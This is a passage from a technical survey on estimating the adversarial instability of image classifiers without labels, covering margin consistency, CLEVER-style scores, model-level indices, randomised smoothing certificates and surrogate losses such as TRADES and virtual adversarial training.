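| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
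| Median adversarial margin | −16.5% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | 67% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Cat–dog confusions, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Cat–dog confusions, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

The quantiles in the table are for ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps out of 255.

MoCo v2's breakaway risk of 0.254% is consistent with its nearest-neighbour accuracy of zero. The breakaway risk is the probability that a perturbed input is closer to a random other input than to its own original. In a dataset of 10,000 pictures, 0.254% means that on average about 25 of them are closer to the perturbed input than its original is, and one is enough to make the nearest-neighbour match wrong.

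The quantiles also show that these measures depend heavily on the strength of the attack. After 10 steps all three trained versions look perfectly stable, but after 50 steps the version trained on targeted attacks has a median quantile of 75.4%. The step size was 0.001, so 10 steps can move a pixel value at most 0.01 from its random start, which is a fifth of the permitted radius. The zeros after 10 steps therefore reflect the short reach of the search at least as much as the stability of the encoder.

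Adversarial training improved every label-free measure, yet at 50 steps it barely reduced the confusions between cats and dogs. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the perturbations that succeeded against the adversarially trained encoders contain visible, meaningful distortions. Even so, a developer who relied on the fall in overlap risk from 91.8% to zero would have expected a far safer classifier. The measures can also rank encoders differently. Among the standard encoders in the study, one called AMDIM had both the highest breakaway risk and the lowest overlap risk, and no encoder was best on every measure.

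None of these quantities measures instability or bounds the adversarial risk of a classifier built on the encoder. A representation can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary, or cross one after moving very little. The quantities support a firm conclusion only in the extreme case where permitted perturbations of x and z have exactly the same representation. Any classifier that uses only the representation must then give both perturbed points the same label, so if it gives x and z different labels, at least one of x and z is unstable. Overlap risk requires much less than an exact match. It can help a developer compare encoders before any classifier exists, but once one does, attacking the classifier's predictions measures instability directly.

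## Margins, local scores and certificates

An evaluator could avoid much of the computation needed to attack every input if a quantity that is easier to compute separated stable points from unstable ones. One candidate is the model's confidence, which takes a single prediction per input. Others are the steepness of the model around the input, the layout of its internal representations and its response to random noise. Only a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction, can show that a point is stable.

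### Margin consistency

The input margin of x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. For a ball of radius ε, x is unstable when its input margin is at most ε, and instability is the share of inputs that are unstable. Computing input margins exactly takes too long for large neural networks, but the logit margin is quick to compute. Logits are the raw scores a classifier gives each class before converting them into probabilities, and the logit margin is the difference between the two highest. If "cat" has the highest logit at 7.1 and "dog" comes second with 5.6, the logit margin is 1.5.

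Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if its input margins and logit margins rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a threshold on the logit margin can separate stable from unstable points at every radius if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

Suppose first that the model is margin-consistent, and fix a radius ε and a finite set of inputs. Let λ be the logit margin of the unstable input with the largest input margin. Every other unstable input has an input margin no larger than that input's, so its logit margin is at most λ. Every stable input has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ, and thresholding the logit margin at λ therefore classifies every input in the set correctly.

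If the model is not margin-consistent, some input a has a larger input margin than another input b but a logit margin no larger than b's. When the radius ε equals b's input margin, b is unstable and a is stable, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to include b also includes a.

An evaluator working at a single radius needs less than this. The logit margin only has to be smaller for every unstable point than for every stable point, and the order within each group doesn't matter. Estimating a rate requires even less, because an unstable point above the threshold and a stable point below it cancel out in the count.

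The last layer of a network gives some reason to expect the two orders to agree. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space. The distance from an input's features to that boundary is the difference between the two logits divided by the size of the difference between the two classes' weights. If that divisor is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. This approximation holds well enough in practice. When Ngnawé and colleagues used the exact distances instead, the rank correlations described below changed by at most 0.04. It is less certain that distances in feature space reflect distances in input space. Ngnawé and colleagues conjecture that margin consistency appears when the earlier layers preserve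 distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary.

### Attacking a subset and fitting a threshold

Ngnawé and colleagues use the logit margin to estimate robust accuracy from attacks on a small part of the test set:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the N test inputs, with n much smaller than N.
2. Estimate the input margin of each drawn input with an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.
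3. Mark a drawn input as unstable if its estimated input margin is at most ε.
4. Choose the threshold λ on the logit margin that best reproduces the robust accuracy of the drawn inputs.
5. Report the share of all N inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose logit margin exceeds λ.

The first three steps need no labels, the fourth uses the labels of the n drawn inputs, and the fifth uses the labels of all N. The procedure therefore reduces the number of attacks but not the number of labels. Ngnawé and colleagues remark that the same idea can estimate a model's vulnerability on a large unlabelled dataset. To do this, the evaluator fits λ to the share of unstable points in the subset and then counts the inputs in the whole set whose logit margins are at most λ. This estimates instability and does not count the stably wrong points.

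In the worked example, 5,500 of 10,000 inputs are unstable. Suppose the evaluator attacks 500 of the 10,000 and finds 275 unstable. The evaluator then sorts the 500 by logit margin, takes the 275th smallest margin as λ, and counts how many of the 10,000 inputs have margins at or below λ.

A threshold that detects nearly all unstable points would be a poor choice here, although it suits an operator who wants warnings about individual inputs. If λ detects 95% of the 5,500 unstable points but flags 20% of the 4,500 stable ones, it flags 5,225 + 900 = 6,125 inputs, and the estimate is 61.3% instead of 55%. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore try detection rates from 80% upwards and keep the one that fits the subset best.

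The simplest alternative is to ignore the logit margins and report the share of the 500 attacked inputs that turned out unstable. If the true value is 55%, that share will fall within 4.4 percentage points of it 95% of the time. Under perfect margin consistency, the fitted threshold could misclassify only the inputs that fall between two neighbouring members of the subset, typically about 20 of the 10,000, or 0.2 points. If the logit margin had no relation to stability, the fitted threshold's typical error would be about 1.4 times that of the plain share, because the random choice of the subset would enter the estimate twice.

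The attack's downward bias also affects the estimate, because unstable points that the attack misses in the subset lower λ. Unlike a count of successful attacks, the estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound, because a small logit margin doesn't prove that an input is unstable.

### Tests on trained models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images with FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack included in AutoAttack. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

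They measured the agreement between the margins with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of input pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 models. At 0.85, the margins agree on 92.5% of pairs. The other two models, both for CIFAR-10, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, which correspond to agreement on 64% and 71.5% of pairs. Random ordering would give 50%. Ten CIFAR-10 models trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, and five ImageNet models had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78.

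Even good agreement leaves many errors on individual inputs. A threshold that caught 95% of the unstable points at ε = 8/255 also flagged between 12% and 33% of the stable points for the 30 consistent models, and 83% for the two exceptions.

The training methods for both exceptional models enlarge input margins directly. Such training might weaken the correlation between the margins, but this is a guess from two cases, and a Euclidean model that appears to come from one of the same methods had a correlation of 0.66. Robust accuracy does not show whether the correlation is weak. The model with a correlation of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the study. An evaluator therefore has to measure the correlation on the attacked subset before trusting the threshold. This requires no labels, and the correlation varied little with the size of the subset.

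With 500 attacked points, the estimates of robust accuracy were close to the published values for the consistent models but inaccurate for the two exceptions. With 300 points, the average error was below 2 percentage points in most cases. This is only a modest improvement over attacking 300 random inputs and reporting the share that withstand the attack, which would give an average error of 2.1 to 2.3 points for a robust accuracy between 30% and 50%. However, part of the reported error comes from comparing a threshold fitted to FAB with a reference value from AutoAttack, so the margins may contribute more than the comparison suggests. The reported errors are also for the version with labels. The label-free version should behave similarly because it uses the same ranking, but its errors could differ.

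For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the features. They used the attack to estimate the margins of 5,000 training images, then fitted the network to 4,000 of these and kept 1,000 for validation. They call the network's output a pseudo-margin.

| | Rank correlation, logit margin | Rank correlation, pseudo-margin | Stable points flagged, logit margin | Stable points flagged, pseudo-margin |
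|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exception | 0.28 | 0.57 | 82.6% | 51.1% |
| Second exception | 0.43 | 0.62 | 83.4% | 33.0% |

The last two columns again use a threshold that catches 95% of unstable points. The pseudo-margin improves the ranking and needs no true labels, but both models remain less consistent than any of the other 30. The pseudo-margin is also an inefficient way to estimate a rate, since attacking 5,000 fresh inputs and reporting the share that are unstable would estimate the instability rate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. It is more useful when an operator wants a quick warning for each new input.

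Ngnawé and colleagues measured consistency on test images from the models' training distribution. They leave open whether it holds on other data, or on inputs designed to have a large logit margin but a small input margin. A threshold fitted on one hospital's scans may therefore be wrong for another's.

### CLEVER and Quad-CLEVER

An evaluator who knows how fast a logit margin can shrink can convert it into a minimum distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the margin is 2 and no perturbation within the radius can reduce it by more than 50 per unit of distance. Then the boundary is at least 2/50 = 0.04 away, which is beyond the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031. This 50 is a local Lipschitz constant, the margin's steepest rate of change anywhere in the ball, and computing it exactly is as hard as the original problem.

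CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates this constant by sampling. It computes gradients at many random points around x and keeps the steepest. Since a sample will usually miss the steepest point in the ball, CLEVER uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of sample maxima, to estimate the true maximum from the steepest gradients found. The score is the logit margin divided by the estimated constant. Computing it requires gradients but no true labels or attack.

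With the exact constant, every input whose score exceeds ε would be stable, and the share of inputs with lower scores would be an upper bound on instability. An estimated constant doesn't guarantee this. If the true constant in the example is 80 and the estimate from the sample is 50, the boundary may be only 0.025 away, inside the radius. A model that rounds its inputs would get enormous scores whether or not it was stable, for the same reason that PGD fails on it. Ngnawé and colleagues add that a good approximation takes a lot of computing time.

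Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, replace the sampling with a formula. Their system is an object detector, a network that marks the people in street scenes, and the attacker wants at least one person to vanish. For each detected person they define a margin g, the logarithm of the detector's confidence minus the logarithm of the threshold below which it drops a detection. They compute the steepness b of this margin at the input and its curvature κ in the steepest downward direction. A quadratic approximation then puts the distance to the threshold at

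2g / ( b + √(b² − 2κg) ).

This score is called Quad-CLEVER. With g = 1, b = 10 and no curvature, the distance is 0.1. With κ = 20, the slope flattens on the way down and the distance rises to 0.113. The score for a picture is the smallest distance among its detected people. Computing it takes one gradient and one similar computation for each person, and no labels.

Xu and colleagues compared the score with the number of steps that two attacks needed to make the detector miss a person, using two collections of street scenes. The rank correlations were 0.975 and 0.922 for PGD, but only 0.61 and about 0.7 for TOG, an attack designed for object detectors. The high correlations for PGD are less surprising than they look, because each step had a size of 0.005. The number of steps is therefore roughly the distance to the threshold divided by 0.005, and the formula approximates that distance.

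Xu and colleagues propose using the score to decide how many attack steps each picture gets. On the first collection, giving more steps to pictures with higher scores raised PGD's success rate by 3.1 percentage points over giving every picture the same number, with the average held equal. Alternatively, it reached the same success rate with 11.4 fewer steps per picture. On the second collection, the gain shrank to 0.6 points. An evaluator could distribute a fixed budget of attack steps across unlabelled inputs in the same way. The score ranks pictures by the effort an attack needs, and Xu and colleagues do not offer it as a certified distance or a rate.

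### Scores for whole models and batches

Some scores leave out single inputs altogether. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, look at how tightly a model groups its inputs. They run the test inputs through the network, record each one's representation, and sort the representations by predicted class. IntraD is the average distance from a representation to the centre of its class, and InterD is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The Robustness Difference Index is

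RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

If the classes lie 10 units from the common centre on average and their members lie 4 units from their own class centres, RDI is 0.6. Song and colleagues chose predicted labels because those labels reflect the boundary the model actually learned.

The tests of RDI covered six or seven image classifiers on each of five datasets, and five speech classifiers on a sixth. On each dataset, RDI ranked the models in the same order as their accuracy under attack, which was averaged over four attacks for the image classifiers. Adversarial training raised RDI in almost every case. Computing RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD evaluation.

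However, RDI cannot be an estimate of instability, because its formula doesn't contain a radius. A model's instability can differ greatly between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, while its RDI stays the same. On MNIST, a model with an RDI of 0.59 kept an average accuracy of 22% under attack at the radii that Song and colleagues chose. RDI also measures distances between representations, not how far an input has to move before its representation crosses a boundary. Two models with identical clusters can differ greatly in that distance. The agreement in the experiments is evidence only about the models tested, so an evaluator with a different family of models would have to check it again by attacking some of them.

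Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, define a model's certainty on an input as the difference between its two highest probabilities. They sort the certainties for a batch of inputs, take the logarithm of the ratio between each value and the one before it, square the result, and average over the middle 60% of the batch. For example, the squared logarithm is 0.009 for neighbouring certainties of 0.50 and 0.55, and 0.24 for 0.55 and 0.90.

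Hemmati and colleagues used the one-step attack FGSM to perturb images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, either in a growing share of a batch or across the whole test set at a growing radius. The logarithm of the score rose as accuracy fell, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.99. The score could therefore serve as an alarm for a classifier in use, since it requires only the model's outputs. But it describes inputs that have already been perturbed and doesn't measure what an adversary could do to clean ones. A strong attack can also produce wrong answers with high confidence, which may leave the sorted certainties unchanged, and FGSM doesn't test for that. Scores are also comparable only between batches of the same size, because neighbouring certainties move closer together as a batch grows. Doubling the batch cuts the score to roughly a quarter when the certainties are spread smoothly.

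None of the scores in the table uses true labels, though the researchers used labels to measure accuracy or attack success when they evaluated the scores. R-FGSM takes a random step and then applies FGSM, C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for small successful perturbations, and SirenAttack perturbs speech.

| Score | Computed from | Attacks used in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
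| Logit margin with fitted threshold | two highest logits, attacks on a subset | FAB, AutoAttack | rate for one model and radius |
| Quad-CLEVER | slope and curvature at the input | PGD, TOG | order of pictures by attack effort |
| RDI | distances between representations | PGD, R-FGSM, C&W, Square Attack, SirenAttack | order of models |
| Volatility in Certainty | gaps between sorted certainties | FGSM | alarm for a batch |

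### Random perturbations are a different question

The experiment that needs the least computation is to add random noise to an input and see whether the prediction changes. Repeating this many times estimates the probability that a random member of the perturbation set changes the prediction. This probability is zero at every stable point and at most one elsewhere, so its average over inputs is a lower bound on instability, though the bound is usually useless.

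In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities for 229 models. They define probabilistic robustness as the probability that the model still gives the true label after a random perturbation, averaged over the inputs it classifies correctly before perturbation. Only selecting these inputs requires labels. The table shows three CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under random noise of radius 0.03 | Correct under AutoAttack |
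|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

The noise column covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before noise was added, while the last column covers all inputs. For the ordinary model, random noise has an average 2.4% chance of changing the prediction on a correctly classified input, yet AutoAttack finds a successful perturbation for practically all of these inputs. The model trained with random noise scores almost as well as the adversarially trained one in the noise column, but under attack it fails as completely as the ordinary model.

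High dimension explains the gap between random and adversarial perturbations. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size w. An adversary who moves every value by ε in the right direction shifts the score by 3,072·ε·w. If the changes are instead drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, they largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is √(3,072/3)·ε·w = 32·ε·w. The adversary's shift is 96 times this standard deviation, so no realistic number of random draws would come near it.

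Zhang and colleagues consider the random measure more practical for many applications, where the risk only has to stay below an acceptable level. That is reasonable for sensor noise or dust on a lens, provided the noise in the test resembles the noise in use, but the random measure measures the wrong thing when someone is choosing the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues also argue that an input on which the model is "robustly wrong" shouldn't count as robust. They corrected an earlier evaluation that had included such inputs, which an evaluator without labels cannot do.

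### Certificates and randomised smoothing

Attacks give only a lower bound on the fraction of unstable inputs, while certificates give an upper bound. If a method certifies 55% of the inputs, at most 45% are unstable. A certificate requires no labels if it guarantees only that the prediction stays constant. The "certified accuracy" reported in many papers also requires the prediction to be correct, so measuring it requires labels.

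Exact verification methods can determine whether each input is stable, given enough time, but Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at networks with about 100,000 activations, the values that a network's units compute. Faster methods use simplified bounds on each layer and fail to certify many stable inputs. The share of inputs they don't certify is still a valid upper bound on the share that are unstable, but it may be far too high.

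Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, scales to large networks because it treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier from the original one. For an input x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If this answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

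σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The intuition is that a small shift of x moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the majority cannot disappear at once. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

An evaluator has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, using a lower confidence limit, so each certificate has a small probability of being wrong. If that probability is at most 0.1%, no more than about 10 of 10,000 inputs should receive a false certificate on average, which adds 0.1 percentage points of uncertainty to the bound. The method requires hundreds or thousands of predictions per input, but no gradients.

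Attacks give a lower bound on instability and certificates give an upper bound, provided both concern the same model and the same perturbation set. Suppose an attack changes the smoothed classifier's prediction on 3,000 of 10,000 inputs and smoothing certifies 5,500 others. Instability on this sample then lies between 30% and 45%, apart from the rare false certificate. A stronger attack could raise the lower bound, and using more noisy copies of each input could reduce the upper bound, by resolving some of the remaining 1,500 inputs.

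This bracket fails if the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and the attack to the original one. The two can differ greatly in stability, so an organisation that runs the original cannot rely on a certificate for the smoothed one. The certificate and the attack must also use the same perturbation set. For CIFAR-10, the corners of the usual L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from its centre, three times the radius of 0.58 in the example. That certificate covers an L-infinity ball of radius only about 2.7/255.

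### Certification with limited queries

Smoothing works with queries alone because it changes the model. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, ask what a third party can establish about an unmodified model with a sample of inputs and a limited number of queries. The certifier knows which family the classifier belongs to but not which member it is, and has to estimate the classifier's adversarial risk to within a chosen error. Checking the clean prediction takes one query and a true label. Deciding whether the input is unstable is harder because it involves infinitely many perturbed versions.

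Their simplest positive case is a classifier that divides the plane with a straight line, and the perturbation set is a diamond around each input. If the line separates the input from any point of the diamond, it also separates the input from at least one of the four corners. Five queries, one at the input and one at each corner, therefore determine exactly whether the input is stable. By a standard bound, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, so the certificate takes about 92,000 queries.

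If the diamond is replaced with a disc, certification becomes impossible with any finite number of queries. A line that just cuts the edge of the disc makes the input unstable, while an almost identical line that just misses the disc leaves it stable. Only a query in the narrow strip between the two lines can distinguish them, and however many queries the certifier makes, some such pair of lines has no query between them.

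Ashtiani and colleagues therefore relax the task. Their tolerant version only requires the reported value to lie between the risk for a disc of radius 1 and the risk for a slightly larger disc of radius 1 + γ, give or take the permitted error. The certifier can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. For γ = 0.01, 23 corners are enough. A tolerance a hundred times smaller needs about ten times as many, because the number grows with 1/√γ.

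In these cases, each input has a finite set of points around it whose predictions determine the answer for every classifier in the family. Ashtiani and colleagues call this a witness set and prove that a family is certifiable if such sets exist under a condition they specify. Some very simple families have none. One example is the family of all classifiers that answer "no" everywhere except at a single point p. Whichever points the certifier queries, it may miss p, which could lie inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one, so even the tolerant version fails.

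A neural network offered as an online service could in principle have such isolated points, so queries alone cannot certify it unless the certifier also knows something about how it behaves between the queried points. Smoothing provides this knowledge. Gaussian noise lands exactly on p with probability zero, so the smoothed version of this classifier outputs "no" everywhere and is stable at every input, but the original is still unstable at every input that an allowed perturbation can move to p.

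## Surrogate losses for instability

Instability is an average of yes-or-no values, because for each input a permitted perturbation either can or cannot change the prediction. A slight change to the input or to the model's parameters usually leaves this value the same, so its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists and gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues, who split adversarial risk into clean risk and boundary error, add that minimising yes-or-no error is NP-hard in general even without an adversary, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Developers therefore train with a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for the yes-or-no error. A surrogate that compares the model's output on x with its output on a perturbed x′ needs no labels, but it is an unreliable estimate of instability because its value can be far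 above or below the true one.

### The label-free objectives

Write p(x) for the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes at x, and pₖ(x) for the probability of class k. The usual measure of how far the output moves is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · ln( pₖ(x) / pₖ(x′) ).

It is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

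Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used this divergence to train on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled inputs. Their penalty at an input x is

max D( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ) over all r of Euclidean length at most ε.

Ordinary adversarial training measures how far the perturbed output lies from the true label. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) replaces that label with the model's current output, which is why Miyato and colleagues call it "virtual". They average the resulting penalty over all inputs, labelled and unlabelled, and add it to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones. Their main aim was higher accuracy on clean inputs.

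TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, aims at robustness and minimises the average of

L( p(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max D( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) over x′ in B(x),

where L is the cross-entropy. Only the first term needs the label y, and λ sets the balance between the two. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues computed both terms on labelled data. UAT-OT, one of the training methods of Uesato and colleagues, computes the second term on unlabelled inputs. It also holds p(x) fixed as a target during each update, so that training pulls the perturbed output towards the clean one and not the reverse.

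Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use the same penalty and also a version that replaces the worst case with an average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

E[ D( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ], with x′ drawn from N(x, σ²I).

This noise is much larger than the perturbations an attack may use. Carmon and colleagues combine the penalty with randomised smoothing, because a network whose predictions stay the same under large noise has a large certified radius once it is smoothed.

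The divergence depends on the order of its two outputs. Carmon and colleagues point out that the TRADES paper puts p(x′) first, whereas its published code puts p(x) first, as in the formula above. For p(x) = (0.99, 0.01) and p(x′) = (0.60, 0.40), the code's order gives 0.46 nats and the paper's order gives 1.18 nats, so published values are comparable only if they use the same order.

### Searching from a point with zero gradient

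The KL divergence, like the distance between an encoder's representations, has its minimum at x. Its gradient there is zero, so a gradient search cannot start at the clean input. Cross-entropy against the predicted label ŷ generally has a nonzero gradient at x, because the probability of ŷ can still fall.

TRADES avoids the problem with a random start, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every coordinate before running projected gradient descent. This small displacement is enough because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-length step.

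Miyato and colleagues instead use the curvature at x. Near a minimum with zero gradient, the divergence is approximately ½·rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Among all r of length ε, this expression is largest when r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction of steepest curvature. Computing the eigenvectors directly takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of coordinates, about 29 billion for one CIFAR-10 picture. Power iteration finds the direction more cheaply:

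1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at x + ξd, where ξ is tiny (Miyato and colleagues use 10⁻⁶). Since the gradient at x is zero, the result is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as the budget allows, then set r = εd.

Multiplying d by H stretches its component along the steepest direction the most. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, and d starts at (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying gives (6, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0.99, 0.13), which is already close to the answer, (1, 0). The method fails only if the first d is exactly perpendicular to the steepest direction.

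A single repetition gave good training results on Miyato and colleagues' benchmarks, but it is a weak attack for measuring instability. The approximation gives r and −r the same value, although the prediction may change in only one of the two directions. It also describes the surface close to x, so it may be wrong at distance ε. Uesato and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD because earlier work had shown that adversarial training needs strong attacks.

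Under the same approximation, the noise version can greatly underestimate the worst case. The average of ½·rᵀHr over random directions r of length ε is ε²/2 times the mean eigenvalue of H, while the worst case is ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the average is about 1/3,072 of the worst case if one eigenvalue dominates the sum.

### Divergence and changes of prediction

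The prediction can stay the same despite a large divergence or change with only a tiny one. The table shows four changes in a two-class model's output. The last two columns give the cross-entropy against the old prediction, −ln p_ŷ(x′), in nats and then divided by ln 2.

| Output at x | Output at x′ | Prediction changes | Divergence | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy / ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
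| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | yes | 0.0008 | 0.713 | 1.03 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.40) | no | 0.459 | 0.511 | 0.74 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.95, 0.05) | no | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.07 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.60) | yes | 0.856 | 0.916 | 1.32 |

Instability can't be calculated from the average divergence without further information about the model's confidence. If every input's worst case looked like the first row, instability would be 100% and the average divergence 0.0008 nats, whereas if they all looked like the second row, instability would be zero and the average divergence more than 500 times as large.

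For a single input with two classes, the clean confidence provides that information. An attack can change the prediction only by lowering the probability of ŷ to one half or below. This takes a divergence of at least 0.0002 nats if the probability starts at 0.51, and at least 0.637 nats if it starts at 0.99. The divergence of 0.459 in the second row is too small to change a prediction that starts at 0.99. An evaluator who knew the largest divergence in B(x) exactly could compare it with this threshold to decide whether x is stable, but averaging over inputs with different thresholds loses the information.

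### An upper bound from cross-entropy

Cross-entropy against the old prediction does have a single threshold. Suppose that x′ changes the prediction from ŷ to another class. That class has at least as much probability at x′ as ŷ has, and the two together have at most 1, so p_ŷ(x′) is at most one half. The cross-entropy is then at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It is never negative, so for every input the worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is at least 1 if the input is unstable and at least 0 if it is stable. Averaging over inputs gives

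instability ≤ (1/ln 2) · E[ max −ln p_ŷ(x′) over x′ in B(x) ].

This bound holds for any number of classes and needs no labels. It is often loose because an unstable input can contribute far more than 1, since the cross-entropy has no upper limit, and a stable input can also contribute, as the second row of the table shows. For example, suppose 5% of inputs are unstable, with an average worst-case cross-entropy of 2 nats, and the rest average 0.1 nats. The overall average is 0.195 nats, so the bound is 28% when the instability is 5%.

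Capping each input's contribution at 1 keeps the bound valid and lowers it to at most 19% in this example. Counting the inputs whose worst-case cross-entropy reaches ln 2 gives a tighter bound. This count is exact for two classes, apart from ties, but with more classes it also includes stable inputs on which ŷ remains the most probable class with a probability below one half.

The two-class theory behind TRADES contains a bound of the same kind. The sign of a score f(x) gives the prediction, and the label-free penalty is the maximum over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ), where φ is a decreasing loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. If f(x) and f(x′) have different signs, their product is negative and φ is at least 1, so the average penalty is at least the instability. The KL penalty that TRADES uses for several classes does not have this property.

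Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial risk exceeds the lowest possible clean risk by at most this penalty plus a term for the labelled surrogate loss. They tested the bound on a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 3, with ε = 0.1. The measured adversarial risk was between 0.57% and 0.66%, and the bound was 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points higher. The bound was therefore about twice the risk, although they describe the differences as very small, which they are in absolute terms.

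### When the attack is only approximate

The upper bound requires the largest cross-entropy in B(x), but an attack returns only the largest value it finds. The measured average is therefore a lower bound on the upper bound, so it can be above or below the true instability. Suppose a model rounds its inputs, so that gradient attacks make no progress, and its clean confidence is always 95%. The attack gives a cross-entropy of 0.051 nats, which becomes 7.4% after division by ln 2, even if the true instability is 100%. A count of successful attacks on the same model would be zero, which is also far too low but is still a valid lower bound.

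Layer-by-layer bounds, the kind used to compute certificates, can bound the cross-entropy from above, which restores the guarantee. But an evaluator who has such bounds can usually certify predictions directly with them and count the certified inputs, which avoids the looseness of averaging the cross-entropy.

Even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can miss a change of prediction when there are three or more classes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of this by Robey and colleagues. Suppose ŷ is the first class and B(x) contains two extreme points, with outputs (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.48, 0.52, 0.00). The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.73 nats, but only the second changes the prediction. The maximiser returns the first point, and an evaluator who checks only that point records the input as stable. The cross-entropy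 bound still holds, because 0.92 is above ln 2. A better objective for counting changes is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of ŷ, which is positive exactly when the prediction changes.

### Ranking models by a surrogate

A developer may want to know which of two models is more stable without needing to know how unstable each one is. Le and colleagues asked which losses always rank models in the same order as worst-case error does. Their adversary has a budget that it can spread unevenly across inputs, and the usual limit on each perturbation is a special case. Their first theorem shows that the loss must be the yes-or-no error, apart from scaling by a positive factor and adding a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, hinge loss and every other loss that varies with confidence on correct outputs therefore don't always preserve the ranking.

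Their second theorem shows how badly worst-case loss can rank models. For cross-entropy and several other common losses, at every positive radius, there are data and two models such that one model has no worst-case errors and the other errs almost always, yet the model that errs has the lower worst-case loss.

For example, suppose that with two classes, model A is right under every perturbation, but in the worst case gives the true label only 51% probability, so its cross-entropy is 0.673 nats. Model B fails on 90% of inputs, where the true label's probability falls to 49%, and is right with near certainty on the rest. Its average cross-entropy is about 0.9 × 0.713 = 0.642 nats, lower than A's. With ten classes, a correct output can have a cross-entropy of almost ln 10 = 2.30 nats, so a model that is always right can have a higher loss than one that is always wrong. The same arithmetic applies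 to instability if the model's own predictions replace the true labels.

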